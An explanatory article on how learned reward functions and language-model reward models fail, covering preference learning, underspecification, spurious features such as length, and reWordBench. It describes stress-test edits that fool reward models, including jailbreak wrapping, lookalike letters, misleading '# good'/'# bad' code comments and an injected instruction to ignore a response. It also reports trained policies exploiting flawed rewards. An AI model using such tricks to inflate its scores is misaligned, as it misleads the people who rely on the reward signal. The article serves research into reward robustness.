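# Fragility of learned reward functions: how small input changes alter reward models and what distance measures reveal

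## How a reward function is learned and used to train a policy

A reward function assigns a number to each thing an artificial agent might do, as a measure of how good it is. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour by trial and error to maximise the total of these numbers. Designers can write a reward function for chess by hand, giving one point for a win and none for a loss. Most tasks outside games cannot be scored by a handwritten rule, so designers fit the reward function to human judgements or examples, usually with a neural network.

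A learned reward function approximates the true reward, meaning the one its designers had in mind, and it can be fragile. Two inputs that a person would call equally good may get very different scores, or an edit that ruins an answer may leave its score unchanged. An agent trained on such scores may do something its designers never wanted. Researchers study this problem mainly by altering inputs and observing the scores, and by defining distances that measure how far a learned reward function is from the true reward.

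### States, returns and regret

R Documentation's *Cliff Walking Gridworld MDP* describes a standard teaching example, a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and a cliff fills the squares between the two. Each step earns a reward of −1, but a step off the cliff earns −100 and returns the agent to the start.

Each square is a state and each move (up, down, left or right) is an action. A transition consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. The whole task is a Markov decision process, which *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) defines by six items: the states, the actions, a distribution over starting states, the probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ of each next state, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means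 that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

The return of a trajectory $\tau$, a sequence of states and actions, is the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$g(\tau;R) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

The shortest safe route (one step up, eleven right, one down) has a return of −13 with $\gamma = 1$, the usual choice for this grid. With $\gamma = 0.9$, later steps count for less, so the same route has a return of about −7.5.

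A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. A policy's regret is the true return lost by following it instead of an optimal policy. A policy that avoids the cliff by climbing to the top row before crossing takes 17 steps, so its return is −17 and its regret is 4. A policy that steps off the cliff once and then takes the short route has a return of −113 and a regret of 100.

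### Learning the reward from comparisons

A person can write the reward for the grid by hand, but a reward for scrambling an egg is harder to write. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that a robot's reward for this task would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and it is unclear which function. People can still recognise a better attempt, and the paper's method needs only those judgements.

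Their system runs three processes at the same time. The policy acts in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to increase the reward that a neural network predicts. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marks which clip is better, that the two are tied, or that they can't be compared. The system keeps refitting the network to all the comparisons collected so far. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

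To get from "this clip is better" to a number, the method relies on the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each item has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability of each verdict:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

For clips, $r_A$ is the sum of predicted rewards over the steps of clip A. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

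Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 1. The gap is 2, and the model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. If a small edit to A lowers its score to 0.5, the gap becomes −0.5 and the prediction falls to 38%. That change may be right if the edit made A worse, but it reveals a flaw in the reward function if the edit only moved a comma.

Training adjusts the network to minimise $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over the recorded comparisons. This loss is 0.13 when the chosen item scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and 0.97 when it scores 0.5 points lower, so training pushes the chosen item's score up relative to the other. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before they train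 a policy on them.

The formula also assumes that raters' errors vanish as the gap grows, but real raters sometimes press the wrong button however clear the case. Christiano and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the rater answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 88% prediction to 84% and caps every prediction at 95%. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) raises a deeper objection. It calls summing rewards over a clip flawed and proposes a model based on regret. In the cliff grid, for example, a clip of three safe steps towards the goal and a clip of three safe steps away from it both sum to −3. The standard model therefore gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, though almost any human judge would favour the first. A model based on regret can distinguish them because steps away from the goal lose return.

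### Learning the reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that explains an expert's trajectories, so it learns from examples of good behaviour rather than judgements of behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for a policy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts IRL with behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly without estimating a reward. Most IRL algorithms repeatedly work out how an agent would behave under the current reward estimate, then adjust the estimate to bring that behaviour closer to the demonstrations.

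IRL is attractive because the reward function it learns might carry over to situations the expert never showed, but many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. Someone who watches an expert walk the 13-step route along the cliff can infer that short routes are good, but not how bad a fall is. The route is optimal whether the penalty for a fall is 100, 50 or 1, because a fall always sends the agent back to the start. IRL also needs an expert who can perform the task. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons instead, partly because people cannot easily demonstrate movements for a robot whose body is very different from theirs.

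### Reward models for language models

In language-model training, the learned reward function is a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one score. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes how developers usually build one. They take an existing language model and add a small linear layer that turns the network's internal representation at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number. They then train the combined network on pairs of responses to the same prompt, using the Bradley-Terry loss above, typically for one pass through the data to limit overfitting. According to *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026), developers start from a language model because judging a response requires understanding both the prompt and the response.

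Each training comparison is between responses to the same prompt, so the loss does not constrain how scores for different prompts relate. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. *RRC* (2026) contrasts scalar reward models with generative ones, in which a language model reads two responses together and outputs a label for the preferred one instead of a score.

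Training a policy against a reward model is simpler in structure than the cliff grid, as Lambert's comparison of the two settings makes clear.

| | Cliff grid | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | a square | a prompt |
| Action | one move | a complete response |
| Next state | a neighbouring square, or the start after a fall | usually none; the episode ends |
| Reward | −1 or −100 at each step, set by the designer | one score for the whole response, from the reward model |
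| Policy before training | random | a pretrained language model |

The training loop draws a prompt from a dataset, lets the policy write a response, has the reward model score it, and changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A second term holds the policy near its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r_\theta(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

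Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r_\theta$ the reward model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, usually the policy as it was before this stage. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the policy's output distribution differs from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference.

The formula has an exact solution, which training only approximates. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The odds of response A against response B are therefore the reference odds times $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, a reward gap $r_A - r_B$ of 2 multiplies the odds by about 55, and a gap of −0.5 multiplies them by about 0.37. A modest error in a score can therefore cause a large error in behaviour, and a smaller $\beta$ makes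 that error larger.

Besides learned reward models, developers now train with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. According to Lambert, learned preferences apply where quality is hard to define, in style and the subtler things people like about a response.

### What counts as fragile

A correct reward function can give very different scores to similar inputs, so a large change in score after a small change in input does not by itself show that the function is fragile. In the cliff grid, the correct reward from the start square is −1 for a step up and −100 for a step to the right. Likewise, adding "not" to sound medical advice can make it dangerous, in which case the score should fall.

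The fault lies in a mismatch with the true reward. Write $R$ for the true reward and $\hat R$ for the learned one, put both on a common scale, and take two inputs $u$ and $u'$ that differ only slightly. The quantity of interest is

$$\big[\hat R(u) - \hat R(u')\big] - \big[R(u) - R(u')\big].$$

It can be large because the learned score jumps where the true reward is flat, or because the learned score stays flat where the true reward is steep. (Choosing the common scale takes care, since reward functions with quite different numbers can be equivalent in the policies they favour.)

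In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define two kinds of adversarial example for image classifiers. A sensitivity example is a small perturbation that changes the classifier's output while the correct label is assumed to stay the same. An invariance example is a small perturbation that changes the correct label but not the output. In one invariance example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but an overly invariant classifier still outputs 3. They also prove that it is as hard to construct a distance measure that always places inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels as it is to solve the classification task itself. Likewise, for reward models, counting changed characters will not separate harmless edits from harmful ones, so someone has to judge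 how an edit affects the meaning.

For text, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, assume that the true reward depends only on the question and on attributes that determine quality, such as factuality and relevance. A good reward model would respond to these attributes and ignore others, such as length and formatting, that may correlate with quality in the training data without being part of it. The distinction is not always clear, however. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, require that inputs with the same meaning get similar scores, but concede that putting quotation marks around a response keeps its meaning and arguably worsens its style, so a somewhat lower score would be defensible. They therefore apply the same change to both responses in a pair and mainly check whether the better one still scores higher.

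That choice affects how to interpret any result on fragility, because the raw scores of a pair can change without changing their ranking. If adding quotation marks lowers A's score from 3 to 0 and B's from 1 to −2, the gap stays at 2 and the predicted preference for A remains 88%. The change can still affect training, because the policy can produce either format, and unquoted B, at 1, scores higher than quoted A, at 0.

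The size of an error in the learned scores is a poor guide to its effect on the ranking of policies. Suppose a learned reward for the cliff grid gives the fall a reward of −50 instead of −100. That is an error of 50 on a single transition, but the optimal route does not change, so the regret is zero. Suppose instead that the learned reward is correct for the fall but gives −1.5 instead of −1 for every step into the row beside the cliff. No score is off by more than 0.5, but the short route makes twelve such steps, so its learned return is −19, while a 15-step route one row higher makes only two and has a learned return of −16. A policy optimised for this reward takes the longer route, with a true regret of 2.

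A policy can also behave well when its reward function is wrong. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, warn that a policy trained alongside a reward model may do well even when a new policy trained on the same rewards would not. Gleave and colleagues give an example with three states. The user ranks A above B above C, but the learned reward ranks A above C above B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and nobody notices the error. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

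## Why the training data leave much of the reward function undetermined

A reward model has millions or billions of parameters, and human comparisons test its scores on only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Many parameter settings fit those comparisons about equally well but give different scores on other inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls this problem, which occurs across machine learning, underspecification. One of its case studies compares copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The copies varied widely in how much they relied on stereotyped associations as shortcuts.

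### Inputs absent from the data

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to fit the inputs in the dataset. The same parameters also produce scores for inputs outside it, and those scores depend on the network's architecture, its starting parameters and chance. McKinney and colleagues describe the reward for such inputs as "largely unconstrained by the data". In a two-room gridworld, their networks gave spuriously high rewards in the room the agent rarely visited.

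Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much the seed alone matters. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, then turned each copy into a reward model five times using the same human comparisons. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size, and within each such group only the seeds differed. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 smallest models scored the better summary higher 65.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, so they had nearly the same accuracy on this test.

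The researchers had a policy write 16 responses to a prompt and took each reward model's top-scoring one. At every model size, two models with different pretraining seeds had different top responses more than half the time. Some of that disagreement is harmless, because several of the 16 may be equally good. But when the researchers scored one model's top response with the other models, those with a different pretraining seed gave it clearly lower scores than those with the same pretraining seed, and the difference did not disappear at larger sizes. So reward models from one pretraining run share errors that come from that run, and training on human comparisons doesn't remove them.

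Reward models trained on the same data can score responses differently even when only their last layers differ. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten output layers, each with about 2,000 parameters, trained on the same comparisons on top of a single frozen language model. The difference in score between the two responses in a pair varied substantially from one output layer to another.

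A reward model's scores also depend on its base model, the language model from which developers build it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports how two reward models scored answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, though the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. The researchers then trained their own reward models from the two bases, with identical data and settings. These models differed most at the start of training in how they ranked words about achievement and words about relationships. The gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training on 77,000 comparisons, then stopped narrowing. Preference datasets probably contain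 few one-word answers, which would explain why pretraining still influences how reward models score them.

### Features that vary together

Suppose a reward model scores a response as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ measures accuracy and $x_2$ measures length. The true weights are (1, 0), since length is worth nothing in itself. But the two features are always equal in the training data, so every score is $(w_1+w_2)x_1$. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) all sum to 1, so each training response gets the same score under all three, and no held-out test from the same source can distinguish them.

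Lengthening a response so that $x_2$ rises by 0.5 while $x_1$ stays fixed changes the score by 0 under the first weights, +0.5 under the second and −1 under the third. A policy trained with $\beta = 0.5$ would multiply the odds of the longer version by 1, 2.7 or 0.14, respectively.

The weights that training finds depend on where it starts. Because the two features are equal, each comparison changes both weights by the same amount, so plain gradient descent never changes the difference $w_1 - w_2$. A model that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), and one that starts at (2.5, −2.5) ends at (3, −2). A million more comparisons of the same kind would determine the sum more precisely but leave the difference unchanged.

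This kind of missing coverage is easy to overlook because the data may contain responses of every length and every level of accuracy, and lack only certain combinations, such as long inaccurate responses and short accurate ones.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that learned rewards can fail badly in simulated robot tasks. For each task, they generated 324 trajectories by mixing an expert's actions with random ones, and labelled all 52,326 pairs using a known true reward, so rater error played no part. They fitted a reward network to these labels, trained a policy on it, and compared that policy with one trained on the true reward.

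| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a two-jointed arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch on a patient's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward assigned a higher return to the worse policy (277 against 124 in the feeding task), so the reinforcement learning algorithm had successfully optimized the learned reward, and the error was in the reward itself.

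In the feeding task, the true reward falls with the absolute distance between spoon and mouth, but the learned reward used the signed difference. If $d$ is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, the two rewards are $-|d|$ and $-d$. They are equal while the spoon stays in front of the mouth, as it did in most of the training trajectories, but at 10 cm behind the mouth the first is −10 and the second is +10. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

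In the reaching task, the data contained a slight correlation between high reward and a fast-moving arm, and the trained robot folded its arm and spun. To test whether the correlation caused this behavior, Tien and colleagues deleted the inputs that play no part in the true reward, such as joint angles and angular velocities. Performance improved drastically, and it declined almost linearly with the number of such inputs they left in. The same deletion did not help in the feeding task, as one would expect, because the misleading feature there is part of the true reward.

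The problem can arise even without preference labels. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) fitted networks directly to the true reward, which is about the easiest form of reward learning. In their gridworld, the agent earns 1 for covering a goal square and 0 otherwise. The network apparently learned instead to output 0 if a goal is visible and 1 if none is. The two rules agree in training because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. The researchers checked this with transitions they built by hand. The network output nearly 1 when they deleted the goal from the image, and nearly 0 when they added a second goal, even as the agent reached the first.

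Policies trained on this wrong reward still did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, including in a grid with two goals. In that grid, the wrong reward was about 0 for covering a goal and slightly lower for everything else, so it correctly ranked covering a goal highest. Michaud and colleagues note that the reward would fail if the world contained an object that deletes all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

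They found a similar shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the reward network attended mainly to the score display. When they removed the display, the network's output became much noisier. A policy trained on that output earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward.

Nobody can list all the features of a text in advance, let alone delete the irrelevant ones. Kobalczyk (2025) points out that latent features of texts often correlate strongly, and that developers often collect comparisons opportunistically and rarely choose pairs to separate one feature from another. Length is a familiar example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that reward models' scores have correlated with length, independently of content quality, since the first language-model applications.

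### What the preference loss leaves open

Even if the data covered an input and separated its features, the Bradley-Terry loss would not determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt. This does no harm when a single model ranks responses to one prompt, but Eisenstein and colleagues point out that it makes the median or minimum score of several models unreliable, because each model's scores may be at a different level. They therefore added a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

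The loss also constrains some score gaps much more tightly than others. Its gradient with respect to the gap $\Delta$, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, has size $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$.

| Score gap | Predicted preference | Loss | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

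*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) presents this as useful because it concentrates training on pairs that the model does not yet rank confidently. The drawback is that the loss is nearly the same for a gap of 5 as for a gap of 10, while the effect on a policy trained with $\beta = 0.5$ is very different. A gap of 5 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by about 22,000, and a gap of 10 multiplies them by about 485 million. If raters always agree about a pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the final gap depends largely on when the developers stop training.

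Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, work out what this does to pairs that nobody compared. Scores add up along a chain: the gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. In terms of probabilities,

$$\ln\frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}} = \ln\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} + \ln\frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}}.$$

In the paper's example, people prefer A to B 99% of the time and B to C 2% of the time. Two trained models both learn the 2% correctly, but for A against B one learns 99.99% and the other 98.01%, each off by about one percentage point. For A against C, the first model predicts 99.5% and the second 50%. (The paper prints 96% for the first, but its formula gives 99.5%.) When the two preference rates are near 99% and 2%, a small change in $p_{AB}$ changes $p_{AC}$ by about 22 times as much.

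The authors then tested for the effect in a real language model by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic preferences about dogs, cats and birds. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In every dataset, the first animal was preferred to the second 99% of the time. The share preferring the second to the third varied from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points, and no example compared the first with the third. The trained models' preferences shifted from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. Some jumps did not occur where the theory predicts, which the authors attribute to biases already in the language model and difficulties in optimisation. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that such jumps happen, but weaker evidence that the formula explains them.

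### When more data help and when only different data do

More comparisons of the same kind do fix this last imprecision, but slowly. If people split evenly on a pair, the estimated score gap has a standard error of about 0.2 after 100 comparisons. If they choose one side 99% of the time, the standard error is about 1, and reducing it to 0.2 takes roughly 2,500 comparisons. Comparing A with C directly takes far fewer judgements, since a few dozen are enough to distinguish a 50% preference from a 99.5% one. Xu and Kankanhalli also prove that a model of rankings over three or more options is less sensitive than the pairwise model, though it requires more work from each rater.

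How much a larger dataset helps with inputs outside the original data depends on whether the extra examples cover those inputs. Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to shrink the difference between their Llama and Gemma reward models, and that many did not close the gap between either model and one built on Alibaba's Qwen. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training included a term that preserves the base model's abilities and may also have preserved its leanings.

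Tien and colleagues trained reward models on 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons, and conclude that the failures persist as the data grow. This holds for reaching (success rates of 4%, 5% and 10%) and scratching (0%, 0.3% and 1.3%), but it understates the improvement in feeding, where success rose from 6% to 44% to 60%. The comparisons also came from only 40, 120 and 324 trajectories, so while the number of labels grew 67-fold, the amount of behaviour to learn from grew only eightfold. The clearest exception was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly as an input. Its learned reward scored the policies incorrectly at the smallest data size and roughly correctly at the two larger ones.

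Two of their other results are less encouraging. When just under 3% of the labels were wrong, a larger dataset appeared to make the policy worse. In a preliminary test, they sampled ten new trajectories from the current policy, labelled them, refitted the reward and repeated this 50 times. This should have supplied the missing examples, but the policy still performed poorly.

No dataset is enough if the reward network's inputs omit information that the true reward depends on. When Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the reward network's inputs in a feeding task, the success rate fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. A policy trained on the true reward reached 99%, even though its inputs also lacked information about the food.

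More training data helps least when features are correlated. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses DPO for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, some of which have no bearing on the true preference. These spurious features can gain weight because they are more common in chosen responses, or because their differences between the two responses in a pair correlate with differences in the features that matter. Both are properties of the data distribution, so the weight can persist even with unlimited data.

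This goes further than the two-feature example, where the features always varied together. Ordinary logistic regression would eventually separate the effects of features that are only partly correlated, provided the model had the right form and included everything that drives people's choices. Reward models for text aren't guaranteed to meet either condition, and a spurious feature can then serve as a proxy for whatever the model lacks.

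To remedy this, Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features. Each response is labelled the winner half the time, so the loss on a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal. In the two-feature example, a single tie with equal accuracy and unequal length forces $w_2$ to 0. The ordinary comparisons then force $w_1$ to 1, though adding more of them without the tie would not determine the weights.

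*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) used a small Llama model to test which ties work best in training. In one task the model recommends one of two hotels, and seven irrelevant fields, such as the age of the building, correlate positively with quality in training and negatively in the test. In the other, safe responses usually contain more emojis than unsafe ones in training and fewer in the test. With 500 randomly chosen ties, test accuracy was 74.6% on hotels and 59.3% on emojis. Choosing the 500 ties that a model trained without ties scored most unequally raised accuracy to 92.1% and 68.4%. A tie that the model already scores equally produces no gradient, so training on it doesn't change the model.

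In both tasks, the researchers planted the spurious features and could therefore vary them at will. Srivastava and colleagues tried to work without a list of spurious features. They had a language model rewrite answers so that one attribute of quality, such as factuality, got better or worse. They also attached pairs of answers to an unrelated question, for which both were equally useless, and labelled those pairs as ties. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose by up to 5.4%, and accuracy on its safety questions by up to 13.2%. The method still relies on the language model to identify which attributes make an answer good.

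That judgement is hard to avoid, because a feature may be spurious for one prompt and relevant for another. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that balancing the lengths of responses in the training data, or separating length from quality inside the model, weakened the correlation between reward and length. Both methods also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

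## How rewording and reformatting change a reward model's scores

Editing a trained reward model's inputs without changing their meaning can show what the model responds to. For reWordBench, Wu and colleagues systematically made 28 kinds of such edits to items from RewardBench, each of which consists of a prompt, a better response and a worse one. They then measured how each edit changed a model's ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the better response higher.

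Nine of the edits follow fixed templates. One puts ten quotation marks on either side of the prompt and the response, another puts spaces around every punctuation mark, and another appends an empty phrase such as "and true is true" five times. Ten edits imitate everyday noise, such as typos, a machine paraphrase, or repeated translation into Spanish and back. The last nine target particular subjects. They shorten the variable names in Python programs, swap the formats of right and wrong answers in mathematics, or wrap a dangerous request in a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's safety training.

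The researchers tested ten models from near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. Seven were scalar reward models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and three were generative, with 8 or 70 billion. The table gives the ranking accuracy of three of them before and after eight of the edits. (The starting figures vary because some edits apply only to some items.)

| Edit | Skywork-Reward 8B (scalar) | InternLM2 20B (scalar) | Skywork-Critic 70B (generative) |
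|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 95% → 95% |
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 89% → 89% | 93% → 92% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Lookalike letters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Better response pasted above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91% → 82% | 92% → 83% | 95% → 81% |
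| Answer formats exchanged (mathematics) | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
| "# bad" after each line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 99% → 99% |
| "# bad" in the better program, "# good" in the worse | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |

Quotation marks and stray spaces barely affect these models' accuracy, but paraphrasing lowers it by 8 to 16 points. Lookalike letters have a larger effect, bringing all three models most of the way down to chance. A Cyrillic "е" looks the same as a Latin "e" on screen but has a different character code, so the network receives different tokens.

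In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution happens to put its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "# Answer". A model can therefore score well by favouring boxed answers. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%, the largest drop among the ten models, while InternLM2's accuracy did not fall. The 73% probably understates how well the affected model judges mathematics, since the box now marks the wrong answer, just as the original score overstated it. Its accuracy when all solutions use the same format would presumably lie somewhere between.

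Labelling every line of both programs "# bad" is a control for the effect of the comments themselves, and it changes little for most models. When the labels contradict the quality of the code, eight of the ten models fall below 50%, although both programs run exactly as before.

### What the accuracy drop leaves out

A drop in accuracy is a net figure, so it can hide changes in both directions. If a model ranks 90 of 100 pairs correctly both before and after an edit, its rankings may all be unchanged, or ten correct rankings may have become wrong while ten wrong ones became right. The accuracy of QRM, one of the scalar models, rose from 71% to 83% when the researchers appended the "true is true" phrases. A measure based on accuracy drops counts this result as better than perfect robustness, even though a meaningless string should not improve the model's rankings.

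Wu and colleagues also found that some edits changed raw scores by a large amount while barely affecting ranking accuracy. They describe their accuracy results as something like a lower bound on the problem, because such shifts in score may make training unstable.

The edits also change the models' ranking on the leaderboard. The scalar model that was most accurate on the original items was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 edits. A developer who picks a reward model by its RewardBench score may therefore pick the one that best fits RewardBench's wording and formats.

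### Whether the edited text is still as good

Comparing rankings instead of raw scores is a good safeguard when an edit affects both responses alike, as quotation marks and lookalike letters do. It is a weaker safeguard for the naturalistic edits, which do not always preserve meaning, according to the paper. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for two species that live in the ocean, and the better response is "Dolphin and shark." After text-to-speech and speech recognition, it becomes "Dolphin in Shark." The worse response, a full sentence about sharks, whales and dolphins, comes through with only one misheard word. A change in ranking could be reasonable here, because the edit garbled the better response and left the worse one mostly intact.

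Paraphrases raise the same concern, though less strongly. A language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, was told to rewrite each text while keeping the meaning completely unchanged, but it may have dropped a detail from a good answer or improved a bad one. For three other edits, including back-translation, the researchers used an automatic measure to check that the new text was similar enough to the old. They report only small-scale manual checks of the machine-made edits, and nobody re-ranked a large sample of the altered pairs. Some of the 8 to 16 points lost to paraphrasing may therefore reflect real changes in quality.

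A few template edits have problems. One encodes the prompt by shifting each letter two places along the alphabet, and it cut one model's accuracy from 92% to 19%. The instruction printed in the paper describes the shift as 13 places, so if the models received that instruction, part of the drop comes from the error. Another edit pastes the better response above the prompt and asks the model to ignore it. This is also odd, because the better response then repeats text the user has just dismissed, which could look like a mistake.

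These objections don't apply to the lookalike letters and the code comments, which leave the content unchanged and produce some of the largest drops in the benchmark. So the brittleness is real, but the naturalistic results are a less reliable guide to its size.

### Pulling a text and its paraphrase together

Wu and colleagues also tried to train a steadier reward model. Their training data consisted of responses that people had rated, so the usual objective was to bring the model's score close to the human rating $s$. They paraphrased every response $y$ into a second version $\tilde y$ and added a penalty for scoring the two differently:

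$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_\theta(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(x,\tilde y)\big)^2\Big].$$

They set $\alpha$ to 10, so a one-point difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase adds a penalty of 10, the same as missing the human rating by about 3.2 points. For comparison, they trained a model without the penalty that treats each paraphrase as an extra example with the same rating. On ordinary chat items, the edits lowered accuracy by 15.3 points for the standard model, 12.2 points for the model with extra examples, and 7.9 points for the model with the penalty.

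The next table compares the standard and penalised models on the four parts of RewardBench. It lists accuracy on the original items first, then average accuracy on the edited ones.

| Items | Standard training | With the paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

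Only part of the penalised model's smaller drop came from better accuracy on edited items. On chat items, the drop shrank by 7.4 points because accuracy rose by 4.3 points on edited items and fell by 3.1 on the originals. On safety items, accuracy fell on both, and the drop shrank only because accuracy fell more on the originals. The paper suggests that this happened because the training data contained no explicit safety examples.

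Some loss of accuracy on the original items is expected with the penalty. A model that gave every response the same score would incur no penalty, so the term pushes scores closer together, and only the human ratings push back. The paper argues that accuracy on edited items is the better guide to quality, since models may have overfitted to the originals. That argument is reasonable for chat but not for safety, where accuracy fell on both original and edited items.

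Surprisingly, training with the penalty seems to give the model more than a tolerance for paraphrase. The model saw only paraphrases in training, but on difficult chat the average loss from all the other edits fell from 17.1 points to 8.9, while the loss from paraphrasing hardly changed (6.6 to 6.4). On reasoning items, the loss from paraphrasing rose slightly, but the losses from the other edits still fell.

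To test whether a steadier reward model also leads to better text, the researchers had a language model write 64 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. They also fine-tuned a model on responses chosen this way. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the outputs, and those obtained with the penalised reward model beat those obtained with the standard one up to 59% of the time. Because such judges tend to favour longer answers, the researchers repeated the comparison on pairs that differed by at most three tokens. The win rates were 58% and 57% for direct selection and 52% for the fine-tuned model. Each figure comes from 100 to 250 pairs, so its standard error is 3 to 5 points and the 52% is indistinguishable from an even split. The judge had also written the paraphrases, so it and the penalised reward model may favour similar text.

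### Rewriting the qualities that matter

A paraphrase penalty teaches a reward model what to ignore but not what to notice. CROME, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, adds training examples for both. It uses ties on unrelated questions to teach the model what to ignore, and rewritten answers, called causal augmentations, to teach it what to notice.

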